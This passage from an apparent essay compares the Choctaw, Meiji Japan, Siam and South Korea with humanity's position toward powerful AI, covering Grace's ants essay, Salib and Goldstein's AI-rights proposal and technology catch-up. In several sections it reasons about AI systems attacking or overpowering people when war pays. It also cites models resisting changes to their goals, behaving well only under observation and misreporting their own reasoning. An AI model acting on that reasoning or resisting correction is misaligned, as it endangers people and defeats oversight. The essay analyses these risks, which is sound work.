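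Courts and police now deter the stronger side from taking what the weaker side owns. A company that wants a farmer's field for a data centre usually has to buy it, even if the field would be worth far more to the company than to the farmer. An AI system would face the same limit as long as it could not overpower or control the courts and police.

### The argument about ants

People who doubt that powerful AI would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. In the 2023 essay *We don't trade with ants*, the AI researcher Katja Grace argues that these skeptics misunderstand the reason. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning inside pipes, driving off crop pests or finding leaks inside walls. Grace estimates that a million ants would eat about $3 of sugar a day and might clean a small cafeteria's floor for about $5, much cheaper than a human cleaner.

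People could not use force to get most of the work ants could do for them, because killing the ants would end it. Grace concludes that humans don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. Nobody can tell ants what to do or promise them payment, and ants may lack the memory to keep an agreement. AI systems can communicate with people, so this obstacle would not apply to them. Even a simple bargain, in which one side moves out of the way and the other leaves it alone, could be worth making.

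Readers of the essay raised several objections:

- *Better substitutes.* Even if ants could talk and kept their promises, people would hire them only if no machine or specially bred ant did the job with fewer resources. An advanced AI system could probably design something more efficient than a person for any task.
- *Ownership.* People can communicate with dogs to some extent, but mostly they own and breed them. Slave owners could talk perfectly well with the people they enslaved.
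- *Trust.* A worker with even a 1 percent chance of sabotaging the job might not be worth hiring, and people could be much more dangerous to an AI system than ants are to a cafeteria.

Grace partly accepts the objection about substitutes, since ants can do things that people cannot, whereas AI may eventually do everything people can. But she replies that AI might become very powerful long before then, so people could still be useful in many small ways.

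The essay refutes the claim that a large difference in power makes trade pointless, but it is less convincing as reassurance. American officials had interpreters, and the Choctaw had shown that they could keep an alliance. The Choctaw still lost their land, and the two sides used their ability to communicate to negotiate the removal.

### Giving AI systems property and contracts

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose giving AI systems legal rights to make trade more attractive to them. Under current law, a company owns its AI system and can delete or alter it at will. A system with its own aims would therefore have reason to resist, and people would have reason to stop it first.

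They describe the danger with payoffs like those for muskets. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000, and the opponent gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does.

A peace contract between people and AI systems would not be enough to prevent an attack, because there might be no court left to enforce it after a successful one. Giving AI systems a right not to be switched off would not be enough either. It would benefit the systems at people's expense, so people would be tempted to withdraw it, and the systems would expect them to.

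Salib and Goldstein instead want AI systems to be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. For instance, a system might design a vaccine in return for computing time. In their model, each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, and the two sides can repeat it indefinitely. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

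They acknowledge that both sides would still attack if each expected the other to, but hope that legal rights would signal peaceful intentions. They also consider the objection that wealth would help AI systems prepare for war. In response, they propose making the rights conditional on AI systems not using wealth to become more dangerous, and denying them any right to privacy, unlimited copying or self-improvement.

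Salib and Goldstein's arithmetic leaves out discounting, the lower value that people and perhaps AI systems place on later gains. They say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But with discounting, the total value of future exchanges may never reach 5,000, however many there are. A risk that trade will end has the same effect. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of it ending after each exchange, the expected total is 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, so attacking yields more.

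Trade is the better option only if the chance of a breakdown at each exchange is below 0.06 percent. With one exchange a day, this allows about a 20 percent chance of a breakdown each year, which seems achievable. With one exchange a year, both sides would have to expect trade to last more than 1,600 years on average.

In their model, the winner of a war also gets nothing after the initial 5,000. But each side can get 1 per round without trading, and a winner might continue to do so. Peace would then be worth more than war only after more than 2,500 exchanges. If an AI system could get 3 per round without people, peace would never be worth more. Restrepo's economy is close to this case, because AI can do all the work and gains almost nothing from hiring people at the going wage.

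Salib and Goldstein agree that their proposal would fail if human work lost its value to AI, or if an AI system could win a war while losing almost nothing. They think only an extremely powerful system could do that, since war destroys resources and the system could lose. If war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40 percent on average from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful equal split.

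A fair split is much less likely between unequal sides. Suppose an AI system had a 95 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy only 5 percent of everything. It could expect to get about 90 percent by fighting, so it would accept peace only on terms that left people with less than 10 percent. The treaty of 1830 was a peaceful settlement of this kind.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Cities in India with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and Israelis became more likely to vote for peace after researchers gave them Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade. But Hindus and Muslims in those cities had provided complementary services. The Choctaw had also traded with outsiders for more than a century, but those outsiders had stopped needing what the Choctaw sold.

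Property rights gave the Choctaw a legal claim to defend, but the United States could still change the law. In the 1830 treaty, Choctaw negotiators with legal training obtained full ownership of the new land in the west, held by the whole nation so that no individual could sell it. By September 1831, before the main removals had begun, Jackson was sending agents to persuade the nation to sell 4.5 million acres of it. In 1898 Congress passed a law that abolished the Choctaw courts and led to the division of the land among individuals. Even so, the Choctaw Nation credits the 1830 form of ownership with supporting its sovereignty to this day.

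Under Salib and Goldstein's scheme, people would grant rights to AI systems, and human courts would enforce those rights at first. If AI systems later became the stronger side, people would need them to keep respecting human property. The scheme gives the systems a reason to do so only while they profit from it.

### Designing the stronger side

The Choctaw had no control over what American settlers wanted, but people build AI systems, choose how to train them and can test them before giving them any power. This is the most important difference from the historical cases, and it makes the Choctaw's experience a poor forecast of how AI will behave. Just as parents feed children who earn nothing, an AI system that cared about people would have a reason to treat them well even if their work was worthless to it.

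The danger remains because, as Salib and Goldstein write, nobody yet knows how to shape an AI system's aims reliably. They cite experiments in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals. A system might also behave well during testing because it is being watched.

Partial success could still matter a great deal, because generosity takes a smaller share of an AI system's output as that output grows, as it would for human elites. For a system with a million chips producing 100 million designs a day, the 38 designs it gave up by not robbing one person would be a negligible loss. Sparing eight billion people would take a much stronger concern for them, unless the system's resources had also grown.

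Developers can correct an AI system's aims only while it lets them or cannot stop them, so they need to find serious mistakes in those aims while the system still depends on people. A useful test is whether it treats people well when it believes it has nothing to gain from them.

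## Societies that learned the technology and kept their independence

A society is less vulnerable to changes in a stronger partner's needs if it can learn to make what it used to buy. Japan is the best-documented example. In the 1850s it could not resist a Western fleet, and it signed treaties much like the one that took control of tariffs away from the Ottoman sultan. By 1911 it had regained nearly all the powers it had given up in those treaties.

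### What Japan gave up

Japan's rulers had kept out most foreigners for two centuries when American warships forced them to open two ports in 1854. They signed a commercial treaty with the United States in 1858, and other Western powers soon obtained similar ones. Cortazzi, Hoare and colleagues (1999), in *The Revision of Japan's Early Commercial Treaties*, describe the terms:

- *Tariffs.* The treaties fixed Japan's import duties, at 20 percent for most goods and 5 percent for some. Britain got cotton and woollen cloth onto the 5 percent list. In 1866 the Western envoys cut the rate to 5 percent for nearly everything.
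- *Courts.* Foreigners accused of crimes against Japanese people went before their own country's consul.
- *Equal privileges.* Any privilege that Japan gave one power passed automatically to the others.

Foreign governments had some reason to insist on their own courts, since Japan had no properly published criminal code and its officials commonly used torture. The equal-privilege clauses did more lasting damage to Japan's bargaining power because they made it very difficult to play one foreign power against another. In 1873 Italy was willing to give up some legal protection for its citizens if they could buy silk inland, but the other powers pressed it to back down. When Japan offered the Americans similar terms in 1878, the other powers said they would claim the same access without accepting Japanese courts in return.

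### What the trade was worth

Opening its ports made Japan richer. *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade* (Bernhofen and Brown, 2005) estimates that in 1851–53 Japan would have needed extra income of at most 8 or 9 percent of GDP to buy what it could have had by trading. Few countries allow such a clean measurement. Bernhofen and Brown point out that outsiders forced Japan from near self-sufficiency into open trade, so the timing had little to do with the state of its economy.

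The method values Japan's later imports and exports at the prices people paid before the ports opened. If Japan exported silk and tea worth 100 at the old prices and received goods that would have cost 180, it gained at most 80 from trade. The true gain was smaller because producing so much silk meant producing less of other things.

An extra 8 or 9 percent is a substantial gain, but Japan's output per person grew by 1.4 percent a year between 1885 and 1900, a rate that adds as much in about six years. The estimate leaves out whatever people learned from foreigners, which may have mattered more in the long run.

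### How Japan acquired the knowledge

For most of the world, the knowledge behind the Industrial Revolution was written in a foreign language. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, searched library catalogues in 33 languages and found that 84 percent of the technical books available in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian. Only 71 of these books were in Arabic.

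Japanese translators also lacked words for much of what the books described. One early cotton mill took eleven years to establish, partly because its founder's technical adviser could not read English and had to wait a year for a Dutch translation of a spinning manual.

The Japanese government set up an office, the Institute of Barbarian Books, to compile English–Japanese dictionaries. The first appeared in 1862 and a much larger one in 1871. The institute's translators built new terms from Chinese characters that literate people already knew. "Telegraph", for example, became *denshin*, from the characters for "electric" and "message". Everyone also had to use the same terms, which is easier when one office publishes the dictionary.

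Private publishers in Japan had little reason to pay for technical translations that competitors could paraphrase. Juhász and colleagues found that 74 percent of the translators they could identify from 1870 to 1885 worked for the government. Japan translated 8 Western technical books between 1500 and 1860. By 1900 it had translated 608, and Japanese writers had produced many more of their own.

Books could not teach everything, so the Meiji government, which took power in 1868, also hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers and sent students and officials abroad. The foreigners stayed about four years on average, and in 1876 they accounted for about 2 percent of government spending. The government made schooling compulsory in 1872, over the objections of many parents, and by 1890 about 91 percent of boys and 72 percent of girls were enrolled. A land tax introduced in 1873 paid for much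 of this. By 1884 Japan was collecting about eight times as much tax per person as China.

### Did the books make the difference?

Manufactured goods made up about a quarter of Japan's exports until 1883 and about 60 percent by 1896. Juhász and colleagues tested whether technical books had contributed to this increase. They first worked out which industries had the most to learn by comparing the vocabulary of English manuals for each industry with that of British patents issued between 1780 and 1852. Textile manuals shared a lot of vocabulary with the patents, while writing about charcoal or spices shared very little.

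Japanese industries that were one standard deviation higher on this scale increased their exports about 12 percentage points a year faster between the early 1880s and the late 1900s, and their productivity grew 1.2 percentage points a year faster. Between 1875 and 1880, before most of the books existed, the same industries had grown more slowly than others.

The estimates imply that these industries grew less than 1 point faster in regions that spoke one of the four main technical languages, and about 7 points slower in other regions. Japan's result is far larger than any other region's, perhaps because Japan had both the books and the most catching up to do.

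Imitation of one successful spinning company is another possible explanation, but it cannot be the whole one, because Juhász and colleagues get similar results when they leave out textiles. The government had imported machinery for several small spinning mills, most of which struggled. In 1883 the private Osaka Spinning Company opened a mill about five times as large, under an engineer who had worked in Lancashire, and its profits attracted imitators.

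They suggest that technical knowledge in people's own language was necessary for industrialisation, though not sufficient. Their evidence doesn't establish that it was necessary, because Japan was the only late starter that translated on such a scale, and it differed from other countries in many ways. The claim that it wasn't sufficient is better supported. China went from about 1,000 technical books in 1950 to more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, but its people were barely richer in 1961 than in 1950, largely because of Mao Zedong's policies.

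### Borrowing late

Japan's government took foreign loans in 1870 and 1873, then none until 1897, according to Suzuki's *Foreign Government Loan Issues on the London Capital Market, 1870-1913* (1991). Officials feared that debt could lead to colonisation. Former US president Ulysses S. Grant helped persuade them to avoid burdensome loans when he visited Tokyo in 1879, the year Egypt's creditors forced out its ruler, Ismail (Association for Asian Studies, *The Mikado, Guranto Shogun, and the Rhapsody of US-Japanese Relations*).

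This caution did not last. Japan paid for much of its 1904–05 war against Russia with foreign money, and by the eve of the First World War its foreign debt had reached 36 percent of national income. 1914-1918-online's *Wartime and Post-war Economies (Japan)* attributes lenders' patience to Japan's alliance with Britain more than to the health of its economy. By the time Japan owed enough to need protection from its creditors, it had this alliance and an army that could deter them, while Ismail had nothing comparable when he ran into trouble.

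### Getting back the courts and tariffs

Foreigners could trade only in certain ports, and Japan refused to open the interior until they accepted the authority of Japanese courts. Merchants in the ports wanted to keep their privileges, but by the 1880s their own governments were more interested in the rest of the Japanese market. Japan also adopted Western-style legal codes and a parliament, which weakened the case for separate courts. As the powers began competing for trade and influence, they found it harder to keep a common position, and Japan demanded more in each round of talks.

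In an 1894 treaty, Britain agreed to give up its courts in Japan, and the change took effect in 1899. Japan defeated China and Russia only after the treaty was signed, so those victories can't explain the agreement, though they probably helped later. The treaty still limited Japan's tariffs on important British goods.

In 1910 Japan gave thirteen countries a year's notice that it was ending its treaties with them. Negotiating with Britain was difficult because Britain already admitted most Japanese goods duty-free and had little to offer in exchange. Japan's foreign minister, Komura Jutaro, proposed lower duties on British textiles and iron if Britain promised not to tax Japanese silk and lacquer. Japan gained control of its tariffs in 1911, with some concessions to Britain.

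Learning the technology protected Japan, but Japan also became a threat to its neighbours. It imposed an unequal treaty of its own on Korea in 1876 and annexed the country in 1910.

### Siam between two empires

Siam, now Thailand, kept its own government without becoming an industrial country. A treaty with Britain in 1855 limited Siam's import duties to 3 percent and gave British subjects their own courts. Siam recovered control of its tariffs only in the 1920s, and for most of that time its economy depended mainly on rice exports.

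Siam's position between British Burma and French Indochina both endangered and protected it. France sent gunboats to Bangkok in 1893 and took the land east of the Mekong. Three years later, Britain and France agreed to leave the central river valley alone because each preferred an independent Siam to a border with the other. Siam gave up more territory to France in 1904 and 1907 and to Britain in 1909, and in return regained some authority over foreigners.

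King Chulalongkorn, who reigned from 1868 to 1910, used this time to build a central administration. He employed Europeans, but for the most influential post he chose a Belgian and later Americans, whose governments had no colonies on his borders. Siam was also wary of foreign loans, because debt to Britain or France might have led to outright colonisation (Gardner 2026).

The king's share of the credit is hard to judge, because Siam owed much of its independence to geography. Britain and France made their 1896 agreement without consulting him, and it would have given Siam little protection if one of them had later sold its claims to the other.

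### South Korea, Taiwan and dependency theory

In the 1960s, dependency theorists argued that rich countries keep poor ones poor by trading with them and investing in them. The economist Andre Gunder Frank, who held one of the strongest versions of this view, expected poor countries to develop most when their ties to rich ones were weakest.

South Korea and Taiwan are the clearest evidence that a country can depend heavily on a stronger partner and still industrialise. Both relied on the United States for defence, for large amounts of aid in the 1950s, and later for a market for their exports. Both became rich industrial countries within about two generations.

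South Korea's government sought out foreign technology instead of just waiting for American companies to develop the country's industry. Park Chung Hee, who ruled from 1961 to 1979, had trained as an officer in Japan and admired the Meiji reforms. He founded a research institute to find and adapt foreign manufacturing methods, and its budget was larger than that of all university science and engineering combined (Juhász et al.). American aid helped establish the institute. Government institutes employed 2,135 researchers in 1965 and 5,628 in 1970.

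In 1976, Taiwan's government arranged for the American company RCA to license an ageing chip-making process and train local engineers. Today other countries depend on Taiwan for advanced chips.

These cases refute the claim that dependence on a rich country prevents development. They are weaker evidence against milder versions of the theory, in which the result depends on the terms of the relationship and on who governs the weaker country. During the Cold War, the United States wanted both places to be strong enough to resist communist neighbours, so it tolerated tariffs and subsidies that it might have opposed elsewhere. A commercial supplier, however, may not want its customers to become self-sufficient. Both places also gained wealth and technical skill faster than independence in defence, and they still depend on American military support.

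### Shelter from British yarn

Japan industrialised with low tariffs, but its silver-based currency gave it some accidental protection. Silver lost more than half its value against gold between the early 1870s and 1897, which made British goods more expensive in Japan. China's currency was also based on silver, but its industry grew much more slowly.

The best evidence on temporary protection comes from France, where mechanised cotton spinners struggled to compete with Britain. During his wars with Britain, Napoleon tried to keep British goods out of Europe. Smugglers still brought them in, but mostly by long routes through the south. Shipping British goods to northern France, which is close to Britain, therefore became expensive, while the cost of shipping them to the south changed much less.

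*Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2015) measures the effect of protection by comparing regions of the French Empire where trade with Britain became more or less difficult. Between 1803 and 1812, the number of mechanised cotton spindles in the empire grew from 380,000 to about 1.4 million. Growth was fastest where trade with Britain had become most difficult, while firms near the Spanish border went bankrupt. The wool and leather industries, which had seen no similar change in technology, did not follow this pattern.

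The effect outlasted the war. Each extra spindle a region had in 1812 because of the blockade led to about three extra in 1840 and five or six in 1887. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2018), the published version of the study, finds that these regions also had higher industrial output per person into the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later.

France taxed or banned British cotton goods after the war, so the industry's persistence does not prove that French spinners could have survived free trade, though their export growth suggests that some could. The blockade gave French firms time to use what they knew about spinning, but it could not have provided that knowledge, which they had begun to acquire earlier. One manufacturer in Toulouse had recruited twelve British engineers, and another in Amiens brought in British workers every year from 1788 to 1790.

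In a 2018 interview with the American Economic Association, Juhász warned against using the result to justify tariffs today. Companies now move technology and staff between countries much more easily, so a country may be able to catch up without protection.

### After the investor has built

A foreign company's investment can also strengthen the host country's bargaining power, because the company can't easily move what it has invested. The economist Raymond Vernon called this form of hold-up the "obsolescing bargain" in 1971. Botswana's dealings with De Beers are an example.

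Suppose a plant costs 100 to build and will earn 160 after running costs. The company can walk away with its 100 before construction, but once it has built the plant, it could recover only 20 by selling the equipment. If local engineers later learn to run the plant, the country could earn 60 from it without the company. The table uses the same equal-split rule as before.

| Stage | Company's fallback | Country's fallback | Company gets | Country gets |
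|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before construction | 100 | 0 | 130 | 30 |
| After construction | 20 | 0 | 90 | 70 |
| Local engineers can run the plant | 20 | 60 | 60 | 100 |

A company that foresees this may refuse to build, or may keep control of something the country will still need, such as new designs or a sales network abroad. Mines and oilfields are therefore more exposed than electronics factories, whose products soon become outdated.

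AI data centres fall somewhere between these. The owner cannot move the building or its power lines, but the chips lose much of their value within a few years, and the owner can delete a model in minutes. A government that hosts a data centre can probably demand more tax or a reserved share of its computing power. The government can't rely on seizing the site to secure advanced AI, because it would soon need new chips and would have only the models the owner had left on the machines.

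### Can a country learn AI as Japan learned spinning?

Japan and the other societies that succeeded had access to useful knowledge, enough time to apply it, a government that could organise the effort, and usually more than one outside power to deal with. A country that relies on foreign AI suppliers can have all of these, though some are harder to get than they were for Japan.

The knowledge needed to build AI models is only partly public. Nineteenth-century manuals explained how to set up a mill, from the dimensions of the building to the care of each machine. An open-weight model is more like a working machine without the plans. A country can run and adapt it, but usually can't use it to build the next one, because most developers keep their training data and some of their methods private. One exception is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in January 2025 described how it had trained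 its R1 reasoning model. Other groups reproduced parts of the method within weeks.

Several governments have tried to build this knowledge at home:

- Swiss public institutions released Apertus in September 2025, along with its training data and code. They trained it on a public supercomputer that uses American chips.
- South Korea chose five teams in August 2025 to develop national models, and planned to narrow them down in stages.
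- India approved a programme in 2024 that subsidises computing power for local developers.

None of these programmes has made its country independent of foreign chips. None produced the strongest open-weight model available in December 2026, which came from a Chinese company and was about three months behind the best closed models. Such programmes are likely to disappoint if the aim is a national model that beats foreign ones.

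National AI models can still be worth the money if building them produces people who can test, adapt and run models from elsewhere. Japan's early government mills mostly failed as businesses, but its translators, schools and foreign instructors supplied knowledge that private companies later used. A ministry with skilled staff and a downloaded Chinese or American model has a much better fallback than one with a weak national model and nobody who understands it.

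The speed of AI progress makes catching up harder. Juhász and colleagues cite research showing that countries adopted new technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. British patents from before 1852 were still useful to Japanese firms decades later, and in statistical tests they predict export growth slightly better than newer patents do. A country that took ten years to master today's AI would be learning methods that its suppliers had long since replaced. But a country can download a model in hours, and AI can translate manuals and tutor engineers. A country that only wants to keep its hospitals and offices running during a cutoff doesn't need to catch up, because an old model still does the work it did before.

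The Meiji government could pay for its reforms because it first established a reliable tax. Governments that wait until AI has reduced their tax revenue from wages may be less able to afford similar reforms. Governments also need officials who can judge which foreign products are worth adopting, but AI companies can usually pay such people more.

Rivalry between the United States and China gives other countries some of the room to bargain that Siam had. Japan's treaties show the danger of promising every supplier the same privileges, which leaves a country with nothing extra to offer any one of them. Agreeing to use only one side's chips and models would be even worse.

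### Learning to check AI systems

Humanity as a whole cannot follow Japan's example closely when it faces AI systems that act for themselves. By 1910 Japanese spinning mills were getting 96 percent as much output from each unit of capital as British ones. Japanese workers could reach that level because they had the same natural abilities as British workers. People can't learn to work as fast as an AI system or to copy themselves, so they would have to understand such systems well enough to check and correct them.

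Even the developers of AI models have no manual explaining how they work. A model consists of billions of numbers adjusted by a training process, and nobody wrote down the rules it follows. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that one of the company's models added 36 and 59 using two processes at once, one that estimated the total and one that worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. The researchers wrote that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

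Such work may eventually let people understand how AI systems work, but until then a model's account of itself is a poor substitute. Testing helps, but it only shows what a system does in the cases people think to try. People also need to keep enough skill to spot a system's mistakes.

A country that falls behind can copy what others have already worked out, but humanity has nobody to copy from. It can gain time only if developers release powerful AI systems more slowly, or if people withhold authority from those systems until they understand them better.

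Some measures that make a country less dependent on AI suppliers could also make AI systems harder to control. An open-weight model protects its users from being cut off, but if it turns out to be dangerous, its maker cannot recall the copies. A new national AI programme gives one country a better fallback, but it also adds a competitor to the AI race and may lead others to test less carefully. Japan's success in learning foreign technology similarly harmed its neighbours.

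A country with its own specialists in how models work can judge a foreign model before buying it, and their discoveries help others decide how far to trust a model. This research also costs far less than training a leading model, so countries with no chance of building one can still contribute.
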